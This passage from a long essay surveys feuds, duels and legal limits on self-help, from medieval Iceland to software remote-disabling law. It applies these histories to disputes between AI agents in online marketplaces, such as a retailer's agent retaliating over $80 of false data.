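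Arbitrators had no police either, but people generally obeyed their rulings because defying one insulted the chieftain who had made it. An arbitrator also had reason to be fair, since the loser might one day judge him.

Sturla's quarrel with a chieftain named Einarr shows what happened when courts and arbitrators could not end a dispute. The quarrel began in about 1157 over the paternity of a child. Courts sentenced both men to three years' exile. Each then confiscated the other's property, and Einarr looted and burned Sturla's farm. Arbitration followed, but Sturla was unhappy with it, and the quarrel went on until he won a battle in 1171. The country's two most powerful chieftains then gave a ruling that both men accepted.

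Historians disagree about how typical this was. In Dunn's summary of Miller, settlements addressed one narrow grievance but not the real cause, and only delayed further conflict. Byock (2024), in *Viking Age Iceland*, gives arbitration more credit for restraining hotheads, and Sigurðsson goes further, concluding that most disputes ended within weeks or months. He traced each dispute from beginning to settlement, so his estimate of their length is probably better. Even so, sagas are a poor sample of ordinary quarrels because quickly settled disputes seldom make good stories.

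### How the Icelandic system broke down

The system lasted more than three centuries, largely because power was spread out. A farmer could leave a chieftain who failed to protect him, and two chieftains in conflict could usually find a third strong enough to arbitrate.

Both restraints weakened as power became concentrated. Church tithes helped some families become more powerful than others in the 12th century, and in the decades after 1220 only about seven chieftains were competing for control of the country. Dissatisfied farmers had fewer chieftains to choose from, and few people could arbitrate a quarrel between two of the seven. Revenge and open warfare increasingly replaced the courts.

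Friedman estimated that even in this period the rate of killings was only about as high as the US murder rate in the 1970s. His count relies on the sagas, which may leave out unimportant victims. He also acknowledged that Icelanders found the violence intolerable.

King Hákon of Norway offered rival chieftains his support, and in exchange they gradually handed him their chieftaincies and became his retainers. That gave him the right to judge their disputes, which he first did in 1242. After Iceland submitted to him, new law codes abolished the chieftaincies and royal officials took over prosecution. Sigurðsson reports that peace followed. The leading families now drew their power from royal office and no longer needed to impress followers by settling their quarrels. They came to oppose arbitration because it deprived them of a share of court fines, and by about 1300 arbitration had almost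 ceased.

### From regulated feud to Perpetual Peace

The Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of German-speaking Europe, took longer to end feuding. A noble there could lawfully wage a feud over a right if he had first sought justice and then gave formal notice. The Golden Bull of 1356, one of the Empire's basic laws, required three days' notice.

Emperors and princes also proclaimed public peaces, which restricted feuding or banned it for a time. Under Frederick II's peace of 1235, victims had to go to court before taking revenge, and another peace in 1486 banned feuds for ten years. In 1495 the imperial assembly at Worms proclaimed a Perpetual Peace, which had no end date.

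The assembly founded the Imperial Chamber Court at the same time. According to Ranieri (2012) in *Reichskammergericht (Imperial Chamber Court)*, this was mainly to compensate for the lost right to feud. Broman and Vanberg use this exchange to illustrate their model of the move from feuds to courts. The princes and cities in the assembly insisted that the court be independent of the emperor, and from 1507 they nominated candidates for its bench. Both the victim of a breach of the peace and the emperor's prosecutor could bring a case.

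The court's ultimate sanction was the imperial ban, which put an offender outside the protection of the law, much as outlawry did in Iceland. The court had no troops, so others had to enforce the ban. At first, willing princes and alliances such as the Swabian League in the south did this. In 1555 the Empire formally gave the task to its Circles, regional groups of territories that raised troops together.

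The court worked slowly. It moved repeatedly and sometimes stopped operating before it settled in Speyer in 1527, and the tax meant to fund it went largely unpaid. Proceedings were entirely in writing, and the rules called for two judges to study each file. *Suum cuique tribuere* (Modéer and Sunnqvist, 2018) reports the findings of the legal historian Peter Oestmann, who studied the court's records. He found that parties had trouble getting a decision and even more trouble having it carried out, which weakened the court's authority and led many of them to settle.

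Powerful rulers could also influence the imperial courts. Schenk's *Knowledge of Production of Normativity at the Imperial Aulic Council* examines the Empire's other high court, which sat in Vienna. In the 1730s the emperor needed Prussia and Hanover to support his daughter's succession. In return, officials quietly delayed lawsuits against their rulers and forced the rulers' weaker opponents to settle. Schenk uses this to challenge historians who have described the court as strictly impartial.

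Feuding continued for about 70 years after the ban. The knight Franz von Sickingen attacked the archbishop of Trier in 1522, and died the next year when three princes besieged his castle. Followers of another knight, Wilhelm von Grumbach, killed the bishop of Würzburg in 1558, and Grumbach seized the city itself in 1563. The emperor outlawed him, and the Elector of Saxony led an army to enforce the sentence. Grumbach's execution in 1567 ended what historians usually count as the last great knightly feud, though princes continued to fight each other in what they called wars.

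### Did feuds keep the peace?

The anthropologist Max Gluckman argued in *The Peace in the Feud* (1955) that the threat of feuding could keep order in a society without a government. His main example was the Nuer of southern Sudan. They married outside their kin group and often lived among other groups, so a feud could set a man's brothers against his wife's brothers. People with relatives on both sides had strong reason to press for compensation. The prospect of a long and damaging conflict also made everyone else more careful.

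Sigurðsson finds that many mediators in Iceland stepped in because they had friends or relatives on both sides and could not fight for either without betraying the other. Mediators in one saga give this reason themselves. Their divided loyalties meant they had to try to be impartial, whether or not they were kind.

But divided loyalties depend on who lives near whom. Keith and Charlotte Otterbein compared 50 societies in 1965 and found that feuding was more common where related men lived together, since these men could form a fighting group with few ties to the other side. Gluckman's mechanism therefore works better among neighbours than among strangers. Two deployers that share a marketplace and many customers will find plenty of people who want them to settle, while an intruder and a victim with no earlier connection may find none.

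Critics also object that this peace did not protect everyone. Dunn notes that feuds took place mostly between people of similar status, because the poor could not afford them. German nobles in a feud commonly burned the villages and drove off the cattle of each other's peasants, since that was cheaper than storming a castle. The historian Gadi Algazi has argued that these raids strengthened lords as a class, because they left peasants dependent on a lord's protection. On this view, two nobles could follow the rules of feuding and lose very little themselves while ruining each other's tenants.

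### The return of feuding in Albania

Northern Albania had its own code of feuding, the Kanun, which provided for truces and made a man's home a refuge from revenge. The communist government suppressed feuding with harsh punishments. After it fell in 1991, the police and courts lost much of their authority while families fought over land from the former collective farms. In 1997 fraudulent investment schemes collapsed, the government lost control of much of the country, and crowds looted more than half a million weapons from army depots. Feuding returned, and some men and boys stayed indoors for years to avoid being killed.

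Estimates of the deaths differ enormously. In 2008 the National Reconciliation Committee, an Albanian group that mediates feuds, told the *New York Times* that feuds had killed 9,500 people since 1991. That would be about 560 a year, or 19 per 100,000 people, which is more than Albania's entire recorded murder rate in most of those years. The official count is far lower. Philip Alston, a United Nations investigator who visited in 2010, reported that it fell from 45 feud killings in 1998 to one in 2009.

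The official figures may be too low, because police can record a revenge killing as an ordinary murder. The higher estimates come from groups whose work depends on the problem, and some of them wrote letters for asylum seekers who said they were fleeing a feud. A British immigration tribunal decided in 2012 that such letters were not generally reliable evidence. Most likely, feuding came back, peaked in the late 1990s and killed far fewer than 9,500 people.

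The collapse of the courts cannot fully explain the return of feuding in northern Albania, because some of the worst disorder of 1997 was in the south, where feuding remained much rarer. Northerners also had a code to go back to, and enough of them still knew it.

### When a ban on feuding held

Feuding returned to northern Albania in the 1990s, even though murder remained illegal, because the courts were no longer a practical alternative for many families. The German public peaces before 1495 had a similar weakness, since they took away feuding as a remedy without giving nobles a court they helped to control. The Perpetual Peace of 1495 provided such a court, but ending knightly feuds still took two generations and the use of several armies.

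A usable court was not enough to end feuding. Any Icelandic farmer who could find a backer could go to court, but the courts could not force a chieftain to obey. Peace came when the leading families gained more from royal office than from winning quarrels. In the Empire, too, the ban on feuding worked against knights because the princes wanted it to, and it worked less well against the princes themselves.

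Three cases are not enough to separate the effect of courts from everything else that makes a government stronger. But they suggest that a marketplace would achieve little just by forbidding its members to disable one another's agents. It would also have to hear an $80 complaint for well under $80, and its largest members would have to accept losing some cases.

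## Why dueling ended, and what statistics show about state power and private violence

Courts gradually replaced feuds, but dueling flourished in countries whose courts already worked. A duel of honor was a fight between two people, under agreed rules, over an insult or accusation. A gentleman in 18th-century London could sue a man who slandered him, but he might well challenge the man to a duel instead.

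### What a duel did that a court did not

Suing over an insult meant repeating it in public, and an award of money did nothing to show that the victim was brave. *Lethality and deterrence in affairs of honor* (Ahn, Shea and Sandford, 2023) quotes advice to Andrew Jackson, later the US president, from his mother, who told him to fight because no legal remedy for such an outrage could satisfy a gentleman. A duel could restore a man's standing even if he missed, because turning up was what counted.

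Duelists followed a strict code. *Dueling for Honor and Identity Economics* (Vahabi and Hassani Mahmooei, 2013) uses a definition that requires both sides to accept the fight, bring equal numbers and carry equal weapons. An Irish code of 1777 had 26 rules. The offended man sent a friend, called his second, to demand an apology, and the other man named his own second. The seconds looked for wording that both men could accept. If they failed, they set the time, place and weapons, and watched for foul play.

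Seconds often settled the dispute without a shot. Ahn and colleagues describe a model by Barry O'Neill that helps explain why. A man who offers to compromise may seem to lack honor, so neither man wants to offer first, but a second can make the same offer without disgracing anyone. A software agent could make such an offer for a company that did not want to be seen backing down over $80.

Duels were also less likely than feuds to escalate. A duel normally ended the quarrel in one meeting, and the loser's relatives were not supposed to avenge him. Ahn and colleagues cite an estimate that an American duelist had a one-in-14 chance of dying. They identified 56 US senators who took part in affairs of honor, three of whom died in a duel. But a duel could not establish who was right, because the outcome did not depend on who was telling the truth.

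### Two theories of what dueling was for

*The Duel of Honor* (Allen and Reed, 2006) argues that dueling was a test of trustworthiness. For much of the period from 1500 to 1900, powerful men gave senior government posts to people they trusted, a system called patronage. Patrons could not easily see who had spent years building what Allen and Reed call social capital, the connections and reputation a man would lose by betraying his patron. A duel revealed it because a man with a lot of social capital would risk his life to keep it.

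A rough example shows how the test could work. Suppose a man loses all his standing if he refuses a challenge, and he values his life at 1,400 units. If the risk of death is one in 14, his expected loss from fighting is 100 units. A man whose standing is worth 150 units will fight and a man whose standing is worth 50 will refuse, so a patron can tell them apart. The patron could not do so if the risk were one in two, because both would refuse, or one in 1,000, because both would fight.

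This theory explains why gentlemen fought over trifles, since the cause hardly mattered, and why they restricted who could take part. It also fits their use of dueling pistols so inaccurate that skill counted for little. If skill had decided the result, accepting a challenge would have shown only that a man was a good shot.

The theory also implies that dueling should have faded once governments began to appoint people on merit. Vahabi and Hassani Mahmooei object that dueling persisted in France and Germany at the end of the 19th century, when both had professional civil services. Ahn and colleagues find no American duels that led to patronage appointments, and many men held office without fighting a duel.

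Ahn and colleagues argue instead that the threat of a duel restrained personal attacks in politics, so that rivals stuck to the merits of their case. For this to work, the risk of death again had to be moderate. If it was too high, nobody would issue a challenge and insults would go unpunished, but if it was too low, the public would stop taking duels seriously. They collected reports of 130 duels from two newspapers in the early 1860s. Just over a third of those with a known cause grew out of politics, compared with about 15% from military disputes, 11% from personal insults and 6% from money.

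These figures record which quarrels led to duels, but they don't measure how many insults the threat of a duel prevented. The claim that dueling kept politics civil comes largely from Southern gentlemen defending their own custom. The threat discouraged true accusations as well as false ones, and newspaper editors often received challenges. If the retailer feared an attack from the data seller whenever it posted a warning, it would post fewer false warnings, but also fewer accurate ones.

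### How dueling ended in Britain

Killing a man in a duel had long been murder in English law, but juries were reluctant to convict a gentleman who had fought fairly. Magistrates came from the same class as army officers and shared their code, as The Regimental Rogue's *Duelling in the Army* points out. *Killing with Courtesy* (2008), a study of English duelists, mentions an 1840 case in which a Scottish court convicted a man who had wounded his opponent, but only of breach of the peace.

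The army's own rules were no more effective. An officer who sent a challenge could already lose his commission, but a member of Parliament called this clause "entirely a dead letter" in March 1844, according to *Supply Duelling* in Hansard, the official record of debates. An officer could suffer more for obeying the law than for breaking it. *Killing with Courtesy* describes a Captain Bulkley, who asked for an official inquiry into another officer's behaviour in 1785. His fellow officers shunned him until he fought the man.

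In 1843 Lieutenant-Colonel Fawcett died in a duel with his brother-in-law. The government refused his widow a pension because of how he died, and Hansard records that Viscount Howick asked ministers whether they planned a more general measure against dueling.

One proposal was a court of honor to judge insults between gentlemen. Prince Albert, Queen Victoria's husband, favored one on the Prussian model. *Memorandum by Sir Henry Hardinge* (1843) gives the Secretary at War's opinion of the plan, and *Letter from Sir John Nicholl to Sir Henry Hardinge* (1844) discusses such courts in relation to the navy and civilians. The government never set up the courts.

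It changed the Articles of War, the army's disciplinary code, instead. *Letter from Sir Henry Hardinge to Prince Albert* (1844) refers to three new Articles. One threatened officers with dismissal if they sent or accepted a challenge, failed to try to stop a duel they knew about, or taunted someone for refusing to fight. Another was more lenient towards seconds who had tried hard to reach a settlement. The last declared that it was honorable to apologize, to accept an apology or to take the quarrel to a commanding officer, and it cleared officers of disgrace for refusing a challenge. The army's 18th-century Articles had already contained both the threat of dismissal and the protection for officers who refused.

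Officers' conduct changed before their opinions did. In 1862 Captain Arthur Robertson faced a court-martial after he failed to challenge a man who had insulted him at his club. His commanding officer had wanted him to goad the man into a duel, but Robertson feared that publishing an attack on the man would lead to a libel suit. He kept his commission. The Spectator wrote that nobody in the army wanted to duel, mainly for fear of dismissal, but that officers still thought a man who could not get an apology should fight or leave.

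Newspapers declared dueling extinct in 1844. Masterson finds in *Cut…paste…fire!* that they kept repeating this while reporting new cases, and that later histories copied the mistake. In 1845 a newspaper reader complained that a member of Parliament had asked the House for protection after receiving a challenge. Sir Robert Peel, a son of the prime minister of the same name, served as a second in 1851. The last documented duel in England between two Englishmen took place in 1852. In 1862 an Irish member of Parliament tried to challenge the younger Peel.

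### Law, class or honor?

The timing gives some support to a legal explanation. *Killing with Courtesy* cites figures for Kent, where shootings fell from 17% of homicides in the 1830s to 2% in the 1840s. But the figures cover only one county and include every kind of shooting. The public outcry over Fawcett's death also came at almost the same time as the new Articles, so dates alone cannot separate the effect of the law from that of public opinion.

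Other historians credit the middle class, which had little sympathy for aristocratic values and gained power in the early 19th century. Many of its members had never accepted the code. Riley, in *Matter of Honour*, describes how officers stationed in Sussex in 1810 tried to provoke local farmers into duels over hunting and damage to farm property. But the middle class was also growing in France and Germany, and Vahabi and Hassani Mahmooei show that middle-class men there took up dueling, so a larger middle class cannot have been enough to end dueling.

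Vahabi and Hassani Mahmooei explain this difference by treating a duel as an investment in social identity, which is worthwhile only if it impresses other people. Dueling could still raise a middle-class man's standing in Germany, where the army expected its officers to be ready to duel even though the criminal code forbade it. In England, a tailor who fought a duel became a stock comic figure. This explanation fits the differences between countries best, but it is hard to test because the clearest sign that dueling had lost its value is that men stopped doing it.

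Law can also change what a duel means. Vahabi and Hassani Mahmooei discuss laws that bar duelists from public office instead of executing them, which let a gentleman refuse a challenge by saying that he owes his service to his country. As of March 2023, Kentucky still required its officials to swear that they had not fought a duel. The 1844 Articles gave officers a similar excuse for refusing, but so had the earlier ones, and officers had gone on dueling. A written excuse was not enough while other officers still despised a man who used it.

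Britain therefore gave up dueling without creating a court to take its place. The *Morning Post* argued in 1862 that abolition should have waited for a replacement, but a gentleman no longer needed to fight to keep his position. A marketplace could try something similar with AI agents by suspending deployers that retaliate and making sure that companies don't look weak for filing complaints.

### Post offices and duels in the United States

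State capacity is a government's practical ability to reach people and carry out its decisions. In *Going postal*, Jensen and Ramey (2020) tested whether it reduces violence by comparing the number of duels in 19th-century American states with the density of federal post offices. They found fewer duels where post offices were denser, and the relationship was strong and consistent.

Post offices are a reasonable measure of the government's reach because, according to the history website Bunk, the postal service operated in more places than any other government institution. Post offices also distributed newspapers, which probably made duels more likely to be recorded in areas with more post offices. That bias would tend to hide the pattern Jensen and Ramey found, which makes their result more convincing.

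However, the study is better evidence about connection to a wider society than about courts. A post office brings letters, money and outside opinion, any of which might discourage dueling, but it does not judge disputes or arrest anyone. Post offices also tend to open where people and trade already are, and Bunk notes that thousands of western post offices closed, moved or changed their names between 1848 and 1895.

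The end of dueling in the South is just as hard to attribute to courts. Ahn and colleagues found at least five duels involving senators in every decade from 1800 to 1860, and none in the 1860s. They credit stronger government institutions, including a much larger federal judiciary. But slavery ended in the same decade, and the Civil War killed about one in eight white Confederate males aged 10 to 44.

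### Police forts on the Canadian prairies

Restrepo (2015), in *The Mounties, Hockey Violence, and the Origins of Peace*, studied the settlement of the Canadian prairies between 1890 and 1920. He measured each place's distance from an early fort of the federal Mounted Police, known as the Mounties. Places further from a fort were more violent during settlement and still are, even though the Canadian state later extended its control over the whole region.

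To test whether people carry this history with them, Restrepo studied professional hockey players. According to Duffy, a reporter for the *Ottawa Citizen*, the sample was 737 players from the three prairie provinces who were active in the National Hockey League between 1980 and 2007. Those from communities more than 100 kilometres from a fort spent an average of 24 seconds longer per game in the penalty box, or about 100 minutes over a typical career. The difference also appears between players on the same team, so it does not simply reflect some teams playing more roughly than others.

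The main weakness is that the government did not place its forts at random. Places far from a fort may also have been far from towns, railways and churches, and rougher settlers may have chosen remote land. Restrepo argues that settlers without protection developed a culture of violence and passed it on to their children.

If he is right, the result is mostly about police. It does not show that police without judges would have done as well, because senior Mounted Police officers also sat as magistrates. A settler near a fort could therefore find someone to make an arrest and someone to hear the case.

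It may be important for institutions to arrive early. According to AMSE, a French economics school, a study of violence after American mineral discoveries found that institutions reduced violence only where they existed before it became normal. But Restrepo also found that a strong police presence during settlement displaced violent cultures that immigrants had brought with them, so such habits can change. They may change faster in software, since a deployer can update an agent overnight, but the companies that run the agents also have habits.

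### Killings on the American frontier

The largest of these studies, *Native-Settler Violence and Weak Institutions on the American Frontier* (Allen, Anderson and Diao, 2026), assembles data on more than 200 tribes in 21 western states during the 19th century. *Native American Database*, a note on the data, reports a total of more than 60,000 deaths.

Settlers may have avoided places that were already violent, which would distort a simple comparison. Allen and colleagues therefore used mine discoveries to identify places that settlers reached early for reasons unrelated to local violence. They found that small groups of settlers in counties with almost no government caused most of the conflicts, and that violent deaths stopped when state institutions arrived. Fewer people also died where a tribe had a strong hierarchy and military strength. This is consistent with the theory that the threat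 of retaliation protects those who can fight but not those who are weak.

The state took part in the violence rather than arriving as a neutral judge. Killings were concentrated in California and the Southwest between 1840 and 1870, and in the 1850s the state of California paid for militia expeditions against Native Americans. *European Recessions and Native American Conflict* (Del Angel, Hess and Weidenmier, 2022) studies conflicts between tribes and the US Army from 1869 to 1890. VoxEU's *European recessions and Native American conflict* reports that recessions in Europe made conflict more likely, and that the newcomers repeatedly drove Native Americans off their land.

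Deaths can also stop because one side has won. If a tribe had already lost its land by the time a county got a sheriff and a court, the sheriff and court did not cause the peace that followed. Similarly, a marketplace might have fewer disputes after appointing an arbitrator only because the sellers that kept losing had left.

### A randomised trial in Liberia

After two civil wars, courts in rural Liberia were expensive, inefficient and often corrupt, and many families had competing claims to land. *How to Promote Order and Property Rights under Weak Rule of Law?* (Blattman, Hartman and Blair, 2014) covers 246 towns, 86 of which were randomly chosen to receive training in dispute resolution. The random choice makes it much easier to attribute later differences between the two groups to the training.

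Over roughly two months, trainers taught about 15% of the adults in each town to do much of what seconds had done for duelists. They showed people how to negotiate their own disputes, mediate between neighbours, control their anger and find settlements that let both sides save face.

A year later, about 5% of residents in trained towns had an unresolved land dispute, compared with 7% elsewhere. But Blattman and colleagues also found more punishment outside the law in trained towns.

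When the same team returned after three years, they found that trained towns had about as many land disputes as the others and were no better at resolving them (Hartman, Blair and Blattman 2018, *Engineering Informal Institutions*). But about 28% of disputes in trained towns involved threats, destruction of property or violence, compared with 48% elsewhere, a fall of 41%. The drop in physical violence alone was small enough that it could be due to chance. Among all residents, the share with a hostile land dispute fell from about 4.1% to 2.9%.

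These figures are self-reported, and residents trained in peaceful behaviour may be less willing to admit to a fight. Hartman and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, because trained residents did not repeat everything they had learned. For example, their answers about empathy and bias were no different from anyone else's.

After the training, residents without political connections felt less secure in their land, while well-connected residents did not. Hartman and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but they had warned that powerful people might use mediation to keep others out of court. The programme was also expensive. They estimate that it would break even after three years only if preventing one violent dispute was worth twice the average Liberian's annual income.

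The trial shows that people can learn to settle disputes less violently on their own. It did not test adjudication, because trainers encouraged villagers to avoid the formal courts and nobody gained the power to impose a decision. A marketplace for AI agents could test directly whether adjudication works better, by offering arbitration to a random half of its buyers and counting how often each half retaliates or leaves.

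## What the law still lets an injured party do alone

Governments that suppressed feuds and duels still allowed many smaller kinds of self-help. In 1768 the English jurist William Blackstone published the volume of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* on private wrongs. He began with remedies that victims could use on their own, including self-defense, taking back their goods and removing a nuisance, and later turned to the courts. English and American law still allow all three, within limits.

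### Force, goods, nuisances and payments

A person may use force in self-defence if an attack is under way or about to happen, force is necessary to stop it, and the force is in proportion to the danger. Someone who hits a fleeing attacker is taking revenge and is liable. A defender who reasonably but wrongly believes that an attack is coming is usually not liable, because there was no time to check.

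Owners who take back their goods get less leeway. They can use moderate force if they catch the taker at once, but after that they have to act peacefully. Blackstone wrote that a man who found his horse at a fair or a public inn could take it, but normally could not break into a private stable to get it. An owner who takes somebody else's horse by mistake generally has to pay, even if the mistake was honest.

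A nuisance is something that interferes with a neighbour's use of land, such as a blocked drain or overhanging branches. Blackstone explained that victims could remove a nuisance themselves because some cannot wait for a court. English judges now limit this remedy to emergencies and to simple cases that would not justify a lawsuit. In *Burton v Winters* (1993), a garage stood a few inches over a boundary. A court had refused to order its removal, and the Court of Appeal held that the neighbour had no right to knock it down herself.

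A safer remedy for buyers is to pay less. Under American sales law, a buyer who notifies the seller can deduct its losses from the price still due under the same contract. A bill introduced in the Nevada Legislature in 2003 had a similar rule for software and data. For a minor breach, it allowed a deduction only if the seller had nothing left to do and the amount was easy to work out from the contract. Like contract law generally, the bill also denied compensation for any loss the victim could reasonably have avoided. A retailer that kept using prices it knew to be false would therefore bear the extra loss itself.

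### Repossession without a breach of the peace

An American lender can usually take back a car without going to court if the borrower stops paying. The rule comes from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on business transactions. Nebraska's version (Nebraska Legislature, *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 9-609*) lets the lender take the property, or disable equipment where it stands, if this can be done without "breach of the peace". An older version of the code applied this condition only to taking property. The current version also applies it to disabling equipment, according to the official comment that the D.C. Council (2000) publishes with its own version of the law.

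The Code leaves the courts to decide what counts as a breach of the peace. Courts have generally held that a repossessor commits one by breaking into a locked building or by continuing after the borrower objects in person. The lender therefore has to stop when a fight might start and go to court instead. The lender is also responsible for any contractor it hires to repossess the property.

### Spring guns and self-help by machine

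A spring gun is a loaded gun with a wire attached to its trigger, so that an intruder fires it by walking into the wire or opening a door. English courts at first made an owner's liability depend on whether the victim had been warned. *Johnson v. Patterson*, a later American judgment, describes *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820), in which a man gathering nuts in a wood trod on a wire and was shot. He lost his claim because he knew the wood had spring guns.

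In *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), the owner of a walled garden set a spring gun there after thieves took flowers and roots worth £20. He did not warn anyone who might come in. The gun wounded a young man who had gone in to fetch a stray peafowl, and the young man won his claim. Mr Justice Burrough said that the owner could not even have detained this trespasser had the owner been present, and that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly".

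The best-known American case is the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Intruders had been breaking into Edward and Bertha Briney's empty farmhouse for ten years, despite boarded windows and warning signs. In June 1967 the couple tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. Edward aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it at his wife's suggestion. Five weeks later Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door and lost much of his lower leg. A criminal court fined Katko $50 for the theft. A jury then awarded him $30,000 from the Brineys, a third of it as punishment, and the supreme court upheld the award.

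The court held that owners can use reasonable force to protect property, but not force likely to kill or seriously injure. It quoted a standard statement of American law that an owner does not gain the right to shoot a harmless trespasser by giving a warning first. Under the same principle, an owner can use a machine to do whatever he could lawfully have done in person, so a spring gun might be justified against an intruder who threatened somebody's life. One judge dissented, arguing that the jury should have decided whether the Brineys meant only to frighten people. A deployer whose agent retaliated might well make the same argument.

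A machine can also strike the wrong person. The court cited one spring gun that killed a policeman who had opened the unlocked door of a shoe-repair shop, and another that killed a boy at a chili stand. Meyerowitz (2019), in *Landmarks*, considers what *Katko* might mean for security robots, which can distinguish a policeman from a thief better than a spring gun can. But better identification would not have helped the Brineys, because the man their gun shot was a thief. Similarly, an AI agent that correctly identifies a cheat gains no right to do what its deployer could not lawfully do.

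### Disabling a customer's software

In October 1990 the cosmetics company Revlon told Logisticon, a small software supplier, that Logisticon's warehouse software had never worked properly and that Revlon would withhold further payment. A week later Logisticon dialled into Revlon's computers before dawn and disabled the software. The Seattle Times' *Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone* (1990) reports that, according to Revlon's lawsuit, two distribution centres shut for three days. Time's *No Payment, No Lipstick* reports that the disputed bill was $180,000 and that Revlon said it could not ship up to $60 million of goods.

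Both companies had used self-help, and the second act did far more damage than the first. Logisticon's president said that a small company had no remedies left. Logisticon's annual sales were under $20 million, while Revlon's were $3 billion.

The breach-of-peace rule does little to restrain this kind of repossession, because nobody is at the computer to object. Software sellers wanted a clear right to disable software remotely, which became one of the main disputes over the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for states to adopt. Nextgov's *UCITA gets slight modification* (2000) reports that the commissioners removed the power to disable software sold in shops but kept it for software sold to companies.

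Virginia adopted UCITA, and its version was still in force in August 2026. The Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help* bans remote disabling in mass-market sales. In other sales, a seller that has cancelled a licence can use it only under these conditions:

- The customer must have agreed to this remedy separately, and not just accepted the licence as a whole.
- The seller must give 45 days' notice, describe the breach and name someone the customer can contact.
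- The seller must have no reason to know that disabling the software would seriously harm public health or safety, or gravely harm outsiders.

A seller that breaks these rules has to pay damages, sometimes including the customer's lost business even if the contract excludes it. The customer can also ask a court to stop the seller, and the court must consider the request promptly. The notice period gives the customer a chance to object, as a borrower can when the tow truck arrives. If Logisticon had given 45 days' notice on the day Revlon complained, it could not have acted until November 23, and Revlon would have had time to go to court first.

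Virginia also limits software that acts automatically. Under the state rule in LegalFix's *Electronic regulation of performance*, a seller cannot use a built-in restraint to punish a breach of contract, but a restraint that operates regardless of any breach does not count as self-help. A data subscription can therefore stop working on the day it expires, but a program that shuts down a customer's system when it detects a breach has to meet the stricter conditions for self-help.

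In 2002 the commissioners amended UCITA to ban electronic self-help altogether. According to *Amendments to UCITA approved*, sellers got a faster court procedure instead. But in *AFFECT will continue to oppose UCITA*, Elaine McDonald of Principal Financial Group called the proposed ban "mostly illusory" because of loopholes elsewhere in the law. The Nevada bill, which followed the amended text, contained one such loophole. It prohibited electronic self-help but still let a seller cut off access to an online service after a serious breach. That exception covers much more business now that so many companies rent their software online.

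UCITA never won wide acceptance. Wiggin and Dana's *E-commerce* (2003) reports that only Virginia and Maryland had adopted it, while states including Iowa, North Carolina and West Virginia had passed laws to keep it from applying to their residents. The commissioners stopped promoting it in August 2003, according to the American Library Association's *NCCUSL Announces Decision on UCITA and Press Release* (2003). Remote disabling was only one of several complaints about the act, but even large corporate customers objected to letting suppliers do this.

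### Countermeasures between states

States often have no court to turn to, because the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both sides have accepted its authority. International law therefore allows countermeasures, a term with a narrower meaning here than in disputes between companies. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation to another state but is lawful as a response to that state's wrong. An unfriendly act that breaks no obligation, such as ending voluntary aid, needs no such justification.

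The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set conditions on how an injured state may respond on its own. The Commission is a United Nations body of legal experts. The other state must actually have committed a wrong. The injured state must first demand that it comply with its obligations and offer to negotiate, but can take urgent measures to preserve its rights without waiting for talks. The response must not involve force, must target only the state responsible, and must be proportionate to the injury and reversible as far as possible. Its purpose is to make the other state comply, so it must end once that state does.

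A response can be proportionate without copying the act it answers. When France stopped an American airline from switching to a different-sized aircraft in London on flights from the West Coast, the United States suspended Air France's flights to Los Angeles. An arbitration tribunal accepted this as proportionate. When Hungary abandoned a joint dam project, Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube, and the International Court of Justice found this disproportionate.

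A state that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril", in the commission's words. If it was wrong about the original breach, it may be liable for its own response, even if its belief was sincere. The commission also warns that countermeasures are open to abuse, especially because some states are much stronger than others.

The right to act alone narrows further when a working forum can hear the dispute. A state must suspend its countermeasures if the wrong has stopped and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both sides. Members of the World Trade Organization can suspend trade concessions themselves in response to a breach, but only with permission from its dispute settlement body.

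### What the retailer could lawfully do

The law most readily allows self-help that is quick, reversible, proportionate and unlikely to provoke a fight. People who use self-help are usually liable for their mistakes, though self-defence is the main exception.

The retailer that paid $400 for partly false data can therefore stop using the data, block the seller's agent and buy elsewhere. It needs nobody's permission unless it has promised to keep buying. It can also warn other buyers, provided the warning is true.

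Deducting $80 is harder. If the retailer has a monthly contract and still owes money under it, it can notify the seller and pay $80 less. But if it made a single x402 payment, it has nothing left to withhold, and taking $80 off a payment under another contract could put the retailer itself in breach. Instant payment deprives buyers of one of their safest remedies, so a marketplace that uses it should hold back part of the price for a few days.

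Sending false data in return, flooding the seller's service or disabling its agent would be hard to defend. The sale is over, so there is no attack to stop, and none of these acts would recover the $80. They could also harm the seller's other customers, and breaking into its systems would usually be a crime. The same would apply if the retailer's agent did these things automatically.

Liability for mistakes raises the certainty the retailer needs before it acts. In the earlier example, disabling the seller's agent was worthwhile at 25% certainty because somebody else bore the cost of a mistake. If the retailer had to pay an innocent owner's $1,500 loss, it would need to be more than 96% sure. Liability works as a deterrent only if the innocent owner can identify the attacker and collect the money.

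### Should the law allow more self-help?

The American law professors Richard Epstein (*The Theory and Practice of Self-Help*, 2005) and Douglas Lichtman (*How the Law Responds to Self-Help*, 2005) argue that self-help can be cheaper and faster than going to court. This is clearly true for claims as small as the retailer's $80.

Self-help can also benefit people who keep their promises. Suppose a lawsuit would add $1,000 to the cost of each repossession, and one borrower in 20 defaults. A lender that had to sue every time would need to charge each borrower another $50, including the 19 in 20 who repay.

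The argument for self-help is much weaker when it means disabling another company's systems, because the savings come partly from skipping the checks that catch mistakes. Virginia's 45-day notice period makes errors less likely but removes most of the speed that makes self-help attractive. Software could shorten the wait if a forum could review the evidence in minutes, though the customer would still need time to answer.

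Self-help also favours the side that can do more damage, whether or not that side is right. Remote disabling gave Logisticon power over a much larger customer, but a large supplier could use it just as easily against a small shop. A shop that could not survive three days without its software might pay a bill it did not owe.

Wider self-help could also start an arms race. Customers who expected suppliers to disable their software would pay for backup systems and search for hidden switches, and suppliers would pay to hide the switches better. A US appeals court considered similar waste in 1970, after photographers flew over a chemical plant that DuPont was building and took pictures that could reveal a secret process. The court ruled that DuPont could sue them, reasoning that the company should not have to put a roof over an unfinished plant.

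## Striking back at attackers in computer networks

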